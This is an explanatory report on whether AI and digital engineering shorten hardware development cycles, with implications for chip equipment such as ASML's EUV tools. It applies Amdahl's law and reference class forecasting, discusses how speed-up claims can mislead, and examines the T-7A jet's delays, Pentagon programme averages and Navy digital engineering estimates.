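# Evidence that AI and simulation shorten hardware development, and what it implies for chip equipment

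## How a shortened development cycle is measured

Each new generation of the specialised machines that make computer chips takes years to develop. To estimate how much sooner a new machine would be ready if AI did much of the engineering, we can first calculate how far the hours saved in design bring forward the finished machine, which is usually less than people expect. The rest of the estimate has to come from the record of industries that have already tried to develop products faster.

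Chip equipment means the machines that make chips. Lithography tools print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, other tools deposit thin layers of material or etch them away, and inspection tools look for defects. The most advanced lithography tools print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. According to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026), one EUV machine is roughly the size of a double-decker bus, contains more than 100,000 parts and costs up to about $400 million. About 200 main suppliers and some 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain contribute to it. To increase computing power, chipmakers need more copies of the current models, which are already in short supply. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, as Xinhua's *ASML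 explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported. Chipmakers also need better models, because the finest pattern a tool can print limits how much circuitry fits on a chip. More factory space helps ASML build more machines, but better models take time to develop, so a forecast in which AI drives very fast growth depends on an assumption about how long the next machine takes.

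A development cycle runs from the start of a programme until customers routinely use the product. A speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one, for either a single stage or the whole cycle. A very large speed-up in one stage can produce only a small speed-up in the whole cycle.

### Stages, and the limit on speeding up one of them

Hardware programmes usually pass through six stages. The years in this table are hypothetical round numbers for a ten-year programme in which AI makes design ten times faster but does not change the length of the other stages.

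| Stage | What happens | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Engineers show that the physical principle works | 2 | 2 |
| Design | They turn it into models, drawings and software | 3 | 0.3 |
| Prototype | They build a first machine | 1 | 1 |
| Integration and test | They make the parts work together, and find and fix faults | 2 | 2 |
| Qualification | The customer runs the tests it requires before routine use | 1 | 1 |
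| Production ramp | The maker and its suppliers learn to build the machine in numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cycle | | 10 | 7.3 |

The general rule is a sum. If stage *i* used to take time $t_i$ and now goes $s_i$ times faster, then

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{t_1}{s_1} + \frac{t_2}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{t_n}{s_n}$$

with $s_i = 1$ for any stage that has not changed. Here that gives 7 + 3/10 = 7.3 years, so a tenfold speed-up of design becomes a speed-up of 1.37 for the cycle. Suppose the design took no time at all. Seven years would still remain, and 10/7 is 1.43. No improvement in design alone can take the programme past that figure.

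This ceiling has the name Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who was arguing about something else. Amdahl (1967) wanted to show that wiring many processors together would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on data housekeeping, which apparently had to happen in sequence. Engineers might halve that share in a machine built for one purpose, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would hold a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations. The formula that later writers drew from it, for a share *f* of the old time that now goes *s* times faster, is

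$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} \;<\; \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Hill and Marty (2017) note in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that if a program spends 75% of its time in a function, making that function infinitely fast makes the whole program at most four times faster.

Other writers have applied the same arithmetic to engineering. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, uses it for chip design. If writing circuit descriptions takes a fifth of the process and AI does it twenty times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.235. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could relieve perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation. That gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4 at most, since somebody must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. Neither figure is a measurement. Wang says the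 one-fifth share is an assumption, and Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic. The formula's result depends almost entirely on the share *f*, and for most industries nobody has published a good value for it.

Whatever share of the cycle each stage takes, a modest speed-up in every stage can save more time than a large speed-up in one. Making every stage of the hypothetical ten-year programme 1.5 times as fast would cut it to about 6.7 years, while making only design ten times as fast would cut it to 7.3. To finish in five years, with design already down to 0.3 years, the makers would have to fit the other seven years of work into 4.7. They would need to build, test, qualify and ramp up about 1.5 times as fast, and all of these stages involve physical things and other companies.

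The ceiling is exact only under assumptions that real programmes break. It assumes that the rest of the work stays fixed, but a better design may leave fewer faults for the test engineers to find, and a hasty one may leave more. Amdahl himself acknowledged that computer engineers had removed their earlier bottlenecks one after another. The calculation also assumes that stages run in sequence. Where they overlap, as Wang points out, the longest chain of dependent tasks sets the finishing date, and speeding up a task whose output was already waiting for a review or a free test slot saves no time.

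### Build-test loops

The sum treats testing as one block of time. In practice engineers build a version, test it, work out what went wrong and build another. One round of this is a build-test loop, and the time a series of loops takes is

$$T = N \times L - O$$

where *N* is the number of loops, *L* their average length and *O* the total time during which one loop overlaps the next. Suppose the three years of prototype, integration and test in the table consist of six loops of six months each. Getting by with four loops saves a year. Keeping all six but cutting each to four months also saves a year. Starting every loop two months before the previous one ends saves ten months, because six loops have five joins between them. A team that managed some of each, with four loops of four months and a one-month overlap at each join, would need 13 months in place of 36. Add the faster design, and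 the ten-year programme takes about 5.4 years, a speed-up of 1.86. That is well beyond the ceiling of 1.43, and no law has broken. AI has simply reached more of the work.

Simulation lowers the number of loops when it exposes a fault before anyone has built the part, but it can expose only faults that the model represents. If the model leaves out contamination or a stray vibration, the resulting fault will still show up on the test stand and take a loop. Well-chosen experiments also lower *N*, since a test that settles two questions replaces two tests.

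A development loop is harder to shorten than it looks because its slowest stages are often mundane. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing and feedback. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by ordinary methods, a speed-up of one to two times. Most of the further savings would come from less waiting. The project's developers thought better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation could in the best case cut it to one or two weeks, a speed-up of roughly 15 to 50 times over ordinary methods.

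Repeated testing is the other large item. Every design change casts doubt on some earlier test results, and engineers who cannot tell which ones have to rerun every test. Wang gives a hypothetical loop of 100 time units, with 20 for producing the design change, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for verification. Producing the change twenty times faster shortens the loop to 81 units. If the engineers can also show that three quarters of the old verification still holds, which takes 4 units of record-keeping, the loop falls to 32.5, about a third of its original length. But if the change affects the whole design, all the tests have to be rerun, the record-keeping saves no time, and the loop takes 85 units. How often real changes affect only part of a design is not yet known, and it matters more here than the speed of the design software.

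Overlap has a different limit, which is that each round of development depends on the results of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, adding engineers doesn't remove the wait for results. Teams can start the next version before the last results are in, but they then design without those results and may need an additional round. Test capacity is also a limit. A test stand that needs two weeks for each version can test 26 a year, so if an AI system proposes 200, most of them will have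 to wait.

### What makes a claimed speed-up misleading

Companies announce speed-ups far more often than anyone measures them. The easiest way to get a large figure is to stop timing early. In the hypothetical programme above, the prototype is ready after 3.3 years instead of six, a speed-up of 1.82. If timing stops at the end of design, the speed-up is 2.17. Both figures are correct, but the speed-up to delivery is only 1.37. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention a drug company that reported cutting the time from discovery to preclinical candidate from at least five or six years to 18 months. A preclinical candidate is a molecule chosen for the tests that precede human trials, so the figure covers only the first part of drug development. Starting the timing late can also inflate a speed-up, because it can leave out months the team spent building its models or writing the specification.

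A speed-up is also a ratio, and its numerator, the time the slower method would have taken, is often a guess. In another case from the same review, an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days. The reported speed-up of about 40 is based on an estimate that each experiment would have taken half a day by hand, but nobody ran them that way. A chemist facing 344 days of work would presumably have chosen fewer experiments, so the fair comparison is the time each method needs to reach the same result. Comparisons with the past have a similar weakness. Wang argues that it makes no sense to ask how many times faster hardware development has become in forty years unless the product, its complexity, the staffing, the technology and the standard of acceptance are all reasonably comparable.

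Many of the figures come from suppliers, which have a commercial interest in them. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported a best-case acceleration of fifty times in one selected part of the design process. Wang thinks such claims deserve investigation but should not be extrapolated, because suppliers choose different tasks, baselines and acceptance standards. For the same reason, multiplying one supplier's speed-up for design by another's for testing does not give the speed-up for the whole cycle. A supplier's figure can still be good evidence that a tool is useful in one stage.

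Leaving out failed or unfinished projects can make a new method look faster than it is. If five teams adopt the method, two finish in four years and three are still struggling after eight, a report on the finished projects gives an average of four years. For chip-design trials, Wang proposes fixing the time limit in advance and keeping any attempt that has not passed by then in the data, either as a failure or as an attempt known only to have taken longer than the limit. The same rule would work elsewhere.

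Comparisons of development time can also mislead when the products differ. A company that upgrades an existing machine will finish sooner than one that develops a new kind, with or without AI, and a company that lowers its testing standards will finish sooner still. Product differences can also hide a real gain, because engineers with faster tools often attempt something harder, and development time then falls little even though the tools helped. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this either, since it assumes a task of fixed size. The distinction matters for a forecast of computing power because a better machine in the same ten years and the same machine in seven are both useful but different outcomes.

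### Forecasting from past cases

Even when the inputs are estimated honestly, a forecast built up stage by stage tends to be too short. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) calls this tendency the planning fallacy and attributes it to the internal approach, in which a planner looks at the parts of the project and ignores how similar projects turned out. A building opens on time only if there are no delays from late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but a project exposed to ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance, has a 65% chance of at least one. Planners who know this and add some slack usually add too little. The stage formula is an internal approach because it includes only the stages and speed-ups that someone thought to write down.

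The remedy is to ask how long such projects usually take. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) turned this into reference class forecasting, a practical method for large construction projects. A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. The forecaster picks a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, establishes how outcomes in that class were distributed, and then places the new project in that distribution.

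Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how comparable teams had fared from the same point. About 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert already knew about these other teams when he made his own estimate, but he had not used that knowledge.

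A forecaster need not throw away what is special about a case. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates have deserved in the past:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{expert's estimate} - \text{class average})$$

where ρ is the correlation between earlier predictions and outcomes. In their example a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, ρ is 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 8,800. The same rule works for development time. Suppose engineers expect a new tool to speed up the whole cycle threefold, comparable tools in the past averaged 1.3, and ρ is 0.4. The forecast is then about 2. With a correlation that weak, moreover, the range of plausible outcomes is only 8% narrower than the range for the class as a whole.

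When Kahneman and Tversky suggested their procedure, nobody had evaluated it systematically. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments in which people who took the outside view forecast more accurately. In his own data, cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7% on average, and forecasts for transport projects had not improved in seventy years. But those data cover roads, bridges and railways, which are well-understood technologies with many past cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

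Both concessions matter for chip equipment. Any case belongs to many classes, and the estimate depends on which one is used. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The next EUV machine is a lithography tool, a class with few members, but it is also a large machine with thousands of suppliers, a precision instrument, and a product whose engineers use AI. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off with a publisher who can compare a new book with the author's earlier ones, which are similar but few, or with all hardcover novels, which are plentiful but too varied. They consider the time a novel product needs to reach the market hard to estimate this way, because the products look too different to compare. They suggest comparing a different quantity, such as percentage cost overruns, which may be similar for two technologies even if their development costs have nothing in common.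 Speed-ups are likewise easier to compare than development times in years, since a jet, a rocket and a drug take very different times to develop but each has an old duration and a new one.

People who expect AI to do most engineering can reasonably object to using reference classes from the past to forecast design time, because no earlier tool resembles such AI. The objection is much weaker for qualification and suppliers' delivery times, which depend on physical processes and other firms' decisions, and the stage formula shows how much those stages matter. Kahneman and Tversky also answered the general complaint that their method almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They replied that a forecaster of limited accuracy who tries to predict the exceptions will also wrongly label many ordinary cases as exceptional.

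Chip equipment makers have published little about whether AI shortens their own development cycles, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Aerospace companies have developed aircraft using shared, linked computer models, SpaceX has built and tested rockets in quick succession, materials laboratories have used software to choose experiments and machines to run them, and drug companies have used AI to find candidate molecules. The aircraft makers' supply chains look most like ASML's, while the laboratories have completed by far the most rounds of choosing and running experiments.

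## Digital design and the T-7A training jet

Digital engineering means developing a product around shared, linked computer models instead of separate documents and drawings. Boeing and the US Air Force chose the T-7A Red Hawk as their showcase for it. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed this two-seat jet to train pilots for modern fighters, and a prototype first flew in December 2016. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reported that almost ten years later the jet had still not entered service, though it could in 2027. Auditors have followed the programme closely, and their work shows where it lost its early lead.

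### From drawings to a shared model

When a programme works from drawings and a designer moves a hydraulic pipe, the teams responsible for the structure, wiring and maintenance manuals must each update their own documents. If they miss something, the error tends to turn up when a mechanic tries to fit the part. Digital engineering replaces the drawings with one three-dimensional model that every team works from. Aviation Week reported in 2021 that the T-7A's model also gave designers a better idea of how a change made for aerodynamic reasons would affect the cost and difficulty of building and maintaining the jet.

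Engineers then simulate the aircraft. To predict airflow, software divides the air around the model into millions of small cells and calculates the pressure and velocity in each. The pressures give the loads on the wings and fuselage. A second program uses these loads to calculate how far each small element of the structure bends and how close it is to breaking. If a wing rib proves too weak, the designers thicken it and run the calculation again. This redesign may take hours or days, whereas a new wind-tunnel model or test piece would take weeks or months. Engineers also use the predicted airflow in a flight simulator, so pilots can try the control software before the aircraft is built.

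Engineers can also use the same model to assemble the aircraft virtually before anyone cuts metal. They use software to find parts that occupy the same space, and they check whether a mechanic can reach every bolt. Suppliers also make their parts from the model. For the T-7A, they drill the fastener holes in advance, precisely enough that parts from different factories line up. This technique, called full-size determinant assembly, removes manual drilling for tens of thousands of fasteners on each jet, according to *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Boeing told the auditors that the technique had cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%.

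All of this should make build-test loops fewer and shorter. The last step is to feed what engineers learn later back into the models. A digital thread is a record that links design, test, production and maintenance data over a product's life. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends giving government testers both, so that they can test a design repeatedly while it is still changing.

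### What the early figures measured

Boeing put the time from concept to first flight at about three years. The prototype took off from St. Louis on 20 December 2016 and flew for 55 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was 21 months before the Air Force awarded the contract.

However, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, called the two prototypes "substantially different" from the later test jets in its fiscal 2023 review, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. Boeing had redesigned the wing and tail, and the later jets also had a different escape system, oxygen supply, electrical system and flight-control software. DOT&E therefore refused to count prototype flights in its final evaluation. The first jet representative of the production design flew on 28 June 2023, six and a half years after the first prototype flew.

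The other famous figure is the time workers took to join the prototype's fuselage sections, which Aviation Week reported as 30 minutes instead of the usual 24 hours. They later did the same with a test aircraft. This made the stage 48 times faster and saves 23.5 hours per aircraft, which is useful to a company that expects to build 351, but comes to about five days over the five original test aircraft. Other parts did not fit as well. In June 2026 the jet still could not fly in rain because its exterior access panels did not seal properly, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). The Air Force had to tape the aircraft up for climate tests.

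### Planned and actual dates

Developmental testing checks the design, and operational testing then checks whether the product works in realistic conditions. Low-rate production means building small batches, normally while some of this testing continues. The full-rate decision allows the maker to build at full pace. The two columns of plans below come from GAO's 2023 audit.

| Milestone | Plan in 2018 | Plan in early 2023 | Actual date or latest plan |
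|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a prototype | – | – | December 2016 |
| Development contract | September 2018 | – | September 2018 |
| First flight of a production-representative jet | – | – | June 2023 |
| Low-rate production approval | December 2023 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| Initial operational capability | March 2026 | January 2027 | Autumn 2027 (planned) |
| End of developmental testing | – | August 2024 | April 2028 for most tests, May 2029 for the rest (planned) |
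| Full-rate decision | September 2025 | January 2027 | January 2029 (planned) |

The 2018 dates understate the programme's delay because, according to Aviation Week, the schedule that Boeing and the Air Force set after the contract award had production starting about a year earlier, in late 2022. The latest testing dates are from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) gives the January 2029 date, citing GAO. The test office's fiscal 2025 review, DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, also puts the decision in fiscal 2029.

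The planned end of developmental testing has slipped about as fast as time has passed. In early 2024, budget documents quoted by Defense One (2024) put it in May 2025. By March 2026 it was the last quarter of 2027, according to Aviation Week, and four months later GAO reported that most of the testing would end in April 2028. About a year and a half of testing was supposed to remain in early 2023, compared with 21 months in July 2026.

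Low-rate production looks less late than testing because the Air Force changed the order of the work. It had planned to finish four test phases in sequence before starting production. When it announced the production approval in May 2026, with a $219 million contract for the first 14 jets, most developmental testing still had two years to run. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official in charge of training aircraft, described this as a deliberate break with a "very serialized approach", as McDonald reported in *T-7A Red Hawk full-rate production delays will not affect LRIP timeline* (2026). If the remaining tests expose a fault, Boeing may have to modify jets it has already built. The Air Force also decided to stop delaying the jet for capabilities that its predecessor, the T-38, doesn't have, so the initial capability planned for 2027 includes less than the 2018 plan did.

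### Which delays better models could have prevented

Problems with the escape system kept Air Force pilots out of the test aircraft until 2023. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, rockets push the seat through the hole, and software decides when to open the parachute. In early tests, the blast was strong enough to cause concussion in more than 20% of ejections, against a limit of 5%. Engineers had coiled the cord over the pilot's head so that no large piece of canopy would remain. Light pilots had an additional problem because the same rocket accelerates a lighter body more, which Boeing's manager for the escape system called "basic physics" in a 2023 interview with Breaking Defense.

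Better models could have caught part of this. The acceleration follows from thrust and mass, and software can estimate the pressure in a closed cockpit. But Boeing and Air Force officials told GAO that there was little data on how such pressure injures the brain, so no simulation could have given a trustworthy concussion rate. Pieces of canopy also stuck to the test manikins, which would have been hard to predict. Nor would a model have settled the argument between Boeing and the Air Force over how to apply the injury standard. That argument was part of the reason 15 months passed between consecutive rocket-sled tests, when the Air Force had wanted one every three months. The Air Force has now finished the last sled test, a simulated ejection at 550 knots (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*).

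Engineers had to adapt the flight-control software to airflow they had not expected. The Air Force wants the jet to manoeuvre with its wings at up to 25 degrees to the oncoming air. At shallow angles, air follows the wing's surface and is fairly easy to simulate, but at steep ones it breaks away into turbulence, and small errors in the model can become large errors in the forces. The T-7A's wings moved in unwanted ways, and a programme engineer told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict such behaviour well. A good enough model would have prevented this delay, but the engineers needed flight data to improve theirs. They could at least correct the problem in software without redesigning the airframe again.

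Air Force experts predicted the software schedule better than Boeing did. In 2023 Boeing planned to finish the software within months. The experts, drawing on experience with this and other aircraft, expected five or six more versions at about six months each. Three years later Boeing itself estimated that it needed four more incremental releases and then a further one to give the Air Force a usable initial aircraft.

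Better models of the aircraft would have done little for the ground simulators. Their high-resolution projectors had clusters of dead pixels that could hide small targets, which officials attributed to a subcontractor building the prototypes outside the clean conditions planned for production. The programme has since switched to a projector that GAO considers slightly less mature. A November 2025 test report, which Breaking Defense reviewed, showed pass rates below 30% on key benchmarks for the simulators, but the Air Force shipped them anyway. Connecting the simulators to a jet in flight, however, is a software task that engineers could rehearse on the ground. GAO expected the formal test of that link in July 2027, nearly three years late, though the Air Force has already flown a first linked exercise, as Singsit reported in *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual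 flight test* (2026).

A digital thread might have helped most with spare parts. By January 2023, more than three years after the deadline, Boeing had delivered about a third of the parts list the Air Force needed to maintain the jet. Government inspectors found over 8,000 differences between the test aircraft and their specifications. One government source told Breaking Defense that Boeing's trouble was "not knowing what they built", which made small faults very slow to resolve. Linked records are supposed to prevent this. They would not have produced the spare parts themselves, though, and in March 2026 mechanics were still taking components from some jets to keep others flying.

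Test aircraft were scarce for similar reasons. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew 42% of the 794 flights it had planned for its two prototypes, because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. It kept one prototype in service with parts from the other. Quality problems and late supplies then delayed one of the test jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*. In January 2025 the Air Force decided to add four jets to its test fleet of five, according to FlightGlobal. More accurate models might have let testers plan fewer flights, but they could not have kept the jets in working order.

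GAO's latest list of causes suggests somewhat more room for AI to help than this history does. GAO attributes the most recent delay largely to extra engineering analysis, unfinished software, and jets that could not fly because maintenance staff and spare parts were short. Analysis and software are desk work, which engineers might finish faster with much better tools. Flight testing would benefit too, because an Air Force presentation from March 2026 described a backlog of analysis that limited which tests the crews could fly next. The shortage of working aircraft would then be a bigger constraint.

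### Boeing's defence, and the contract

In 2023, Boeing told the defence news site TWZ that its models were not flawed, but when pressed said that it was improving their fidelity (*T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*). It also said that flight tests could still bring surprises at steep wing angles, which is a fair point about the aerodynamics. In 2021, both Boeing and the Air Force said that the wing problem had not contributed to the delay at that time, which the Air Force attributed to late initial design work and the pandemic's effect on suppliers. Boeing also said that major surprises in later flights were less likely because its prototypes had collected about 7,000 data points. Stevens agrees that digital tools sped up design work.

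Advocates of digital engineering can also object that the T-7A never fully tested it. GAO found that the programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital twin or a digital thread. A source with direct knowledge of the programme went further and told Breaking Defense that the Air Force has "no digital anything" for the jet. Will Roper, who championed the method as the Air Force's head of acquisition, told TWZ that a first attempt would inevitably get some things wrong and that engineers would still have to learn which models to trust. J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the Teal Group, warned in the same article that digital engineering may "help you get to a wrong answer faster".

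The contract makes it harder to isolate the effect of digital design. Boeing bid $9.2 billion for a programme that the Air Force had expected to cost $19.2 billion, and Lockheed Martin said it would have lost about $5 billion by matching that price. Because the price was fixed, Boeing paid for most unexpected costs itself, and it had lost $3.2 billion by June 2026. Boeing and the Air Force argued over injury standards, who should pay for tests, and technical data. Stevens concedes in Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026) that the government could have been more specific about the data it wanted. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, suggested to TWZ that digital engineering cannot make up for a seriously underpriced contract.

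That is probably right but incomplete, because the price partly depended on the method. Boeing expected to make money at $9.2 billion mainly because it believed digital design would make the jet cheap to develop and build. If that belief produced the low bid, and the low bid led to disputes and limited support for the test fleet, then some of the delay came from overconfidence in digital engineering. How much is unknown, because no one developed the same jet by older methods under a better contract.

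### The speed-up at first flight and at full-rate production

For the same reason, the old duration in any speed-up has to be an assumption. Let *x* be the number of years that a conventional team would have needed from concept to first flight. The T-7A needed about three, and another 12.1 will have passed between that flight and the full-rate decision if it comes in January 2029. Suppose that older methods would have needed the same 12.1 years. Then the speed-ups to the two finishing points are

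$$S_{\text{first flight}} = \frac{x}{3} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{full rate}} = \frac{x + 12.1}{3 + 12.1}$$

If *x* is six years, the speed-up is 2 at first flight and 1.2 at full-rate production, rising to 3 and 1.4 if *x* is nine. These estimates attribute the quick prototype entirely to digital design and assume that digital design had no effect afterwards. They also include the 21 months before the contract award, which better design tools could not have shortened.

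Comparisons that start at the contract don't require a guess about *x*, but they make the T-7A look worse. In 2021 the programme still expected to start production within five years of the contract, against six for the Lockheed Martin F-35A fighter, which would have been a speed-up of at least 1.2 for that part of the cycle. Approval took 7.6 years, a slowdown with a ratio of 0.8, even though the F-35A is a much more complicated aircraft. The full-rate decision will take 10.3 years instead of the 7 in the programme's 2018 plan, a ratio of 0.7, although that ratio depends as much on how realistic the plan was as on how the jet's development went.

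The T-38, designed with slide rules and drafting tables, entered service in 1961, less than two years after its first flight. The T-7A will need nearly 11 years from its prototype's first flight to initial operational capability. The comparison is unfair because the T-38 did not require linked simulators, and the limit on concussions dates only from 2016. The average major defence programme takes over 12 years to deliver a first capability. The T-7A would take nine years from contract to capability, a speed-up of about 1.3, but the average includes submarines and aircraft carriers.

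## Time saved by digital engineering across aerospace programmes

The T-7A is one aircraft with an unusual contract, so its delays cannot show how much time digital engineering usually saves. Averaging across dozens of programmes should partly cancel out the effects of individual mishaps and bad contracts. The Pentagon runs enough programmes to do this, but very few have used digital engineering in full, so their average delivery time is weak evidence of how much time it saves. Most of the better evidence covers single stages of a programme. The most useful figure for a whole programme, a time saving of about 20%, is an informed guess.

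### Delivery times across the Pentagon's programmes

In its July 2026 annual review of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, GAO put the average time from programme start to initial capability at just over 12 years, longer than the year before. The 43 programmes that had reached that point took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not reached it expected to take 12.4. The two groups together average 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure probably reflects unfinished programmes' planned dates more than the actual times of finished ones. Six more programmes had no new delivery date, mostly because of long delays, and GAO expects the average to rise when they set one.

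Delivery times lengthened in the years after 2018, when the Pentagon adopted a strategy for moving its programmes to digital engineering. GAO found that delivery times for the 2019 portfolio had grown 30% beyond the programmes' first plans, an average delay of more than two years. That implies an average delivery time of roughly nine or ten years. In 2024, according to GAO, programmes that had yet to deliver were scheduled to take just over ten years on average.

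These results are weaker evidence against digital engineering than they appear, because hardly any of the programmes used all of it. GAO asked 48 of them about their digital tools in its 2026 review. Only four were building or planning a digital twin of the whole system that met GAO's standard, which requires data to flow automatically from the physical system to the model in real time. The four were an Army assault aircraft, a Navy refuelling drone, a group of missile-warning satellites and a future submarine. All four were still working out how to carry out their plans, and the drone's existing twin received new data once a quarter. Seven of the 48 had or planned a full digital thread. Of the 41 programmes that could test a complete prototype in realistic conditions, five planned to connect it to a proper twin or thread.

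So few users could not have moved the average much. Suppose that a full digital twin shortened a 12-year cycle by a fifth, and that all four programmes had already finished. The average for the 48 would then fall by

$$\frac{4}{48} \times 0.2 \times 12 \text{ years} = 0.2 \text{ years}$$

or about ten weeks. A single troubled submarine could hide that.

The mix of programmes also changed. GAO counted 82 major programmes in its 2019 assessment and 75 in 2026, ranging from radios to aircraft carriers. If short programmes finish and long ones replace them, the average rises even if no programme has slowed down. Cancelled programmes drop out of the average. In late 2025 an Air Force executive recommended cancelling the control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development, and if the Pentagon agrees, the average will no longer include that failure. GAO also leaves out some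 classified programmes, and its individual assessments do not cover the B-21 bomber or the F-47 fighter, which advocates of digital engineering often cite.

The averages are evidence against the claim that linked engineering models alone could halve the time to a usable weapon. Partial versions of the method are common, and the Pentagon's advisers consider such models mainstream in the aerospace industry, so some sign of that speedup should have appeared by now.

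### Estimates of the time saved

Most published claims about the benefits of digital engineering are not based on measurements. The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) cites a literature review on model-based systems engineering, the practice of keeping requirements and designs in linked models. Two thirds of the papers that mentioned benefits offered no evidence for them, and fewer than 1% reported measured benefits.

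In *A Framework for Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Digital Engineering* (2024), Whitehead, Light and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, explain why the effects of digital engineering are so hard to measure. Nobody develops the same weapon twice, once with digital engineering and once without, so no direct comparison exists. Programmes also seldom record their spending on digital engineering separately from other engineering and computing costs, and engineers do not agree on what the term covers. Much of the case for the method consists of projected benefits, with no matching estimate of the costs. Whitehead and colleagues think a programme could still assess its own costs and benefits at any stage if it had collected the right data.

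The most concrete result comes from Aegis, a ship-based Navy system that tracks and shoots down missiles. From about 2007 to 2014, its engineers were developing a version for use against ballistic missiles. The Navy's test agency asked for 12 live firings, but the engineers selected six that covered the extremes of radar performance, target motion, environment and timing, and used the results to check a simulation. After the test agency and the Pentagon's test office accepted the simulation as evidence, the engineers used it to run thousands of other engagements. *Quantifying Return on Investment in Digital Technical Data Packages for Combat Systems* (Fiore and Miller, 2026) puts the cost of each live test at about $37 million, so the six avoided tests would have cost about $222 million.

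This is Fiore's own account of a programme on which he was chief engineer, and he now works for a contractor that supports military digital-twin projects. He and Miller presented it at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, but it is not the school's own study. Their table leaves out the cost of building the simulation, so it gives a saving rather than a return on investment. They also do not say how many months the programme saved. Nobody has yet measured any saving in their other case, a digital model of an enemy missile. The Aegis result is still important because independent testers accepted simulation in place of half the physical tests. Customers would have to do the same for qualification to become much faster.

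The most detailed estimate of time saved is by Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering for Complex Systems*. They studied a Navy team that decides where to put new sensors, weapons and other equipment on the decks of existing ships, and handles more than eighty such changes a year. Because the team had no records of how long its tasks took, Shefa and Topcu asked its leaders for the shortest, most likely and longest duration of each task, then simulated the whole process 10,000 times. When they simulated a version in which the entire Navy had adopted digital engineering, the median project duration fell from 196 days to 98.

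| Kind of work | Median days, current process | Median days, digital process | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the ship as a whole | 86.6 | 9.8 | 89% |
| Exchanging information | 54.0 | 25.1 | 54% |
| Review meetings | 11.0 | 7.2 | 35% |
| Specialist analysis, such as radio interference | 99.5 | 83.9 | 16% |
| Gathering requirements | 28.7 | 24.5 | 15% |
| Whole process | 196.1 | 97.8 | 50% |

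Some tasks overlap, so the rows add up to more than the total. Much of the saving comes from assuming that an accurate three-dimensional model of the ship already exists. A ship's captain can alter the ship after delivery, so the Navy's central records are often out of date. Before designing anything, engineers have to travel to the docked ship, scan it with a laser and turn the scan into a model. Updating that model takes 62 days on average, and the digital process skips this step. In practice, the model would stay accurate only if somebody recorded every change to every ship.

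Shefa and Topcu also assumed that review meetings would be 30% shorter, that the chance of redoing a design would fall from 5% to 3%, and that the chance of a late change in requirements would fall from 10% to 7%. Both processes are simulations, so the 50% figure results from these assumptions and is not a measured difference between two groups of projects. It also covers only preliminary design, so if a ship modification took three years from first request to working equipment, saving 98 days would shorten it by about a tenth.

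The smaller reductions are perhaps more informative. Specialist analysis takes the longest in both versions, and Shefa and Topcu assumed that digital engineering would hardly speed it up. AI might, and they suggest that AI could add to the gains, but they did not model its effect. Their digital process mainly reduces the time engineers spend searching for, waiting for and re-entering information.

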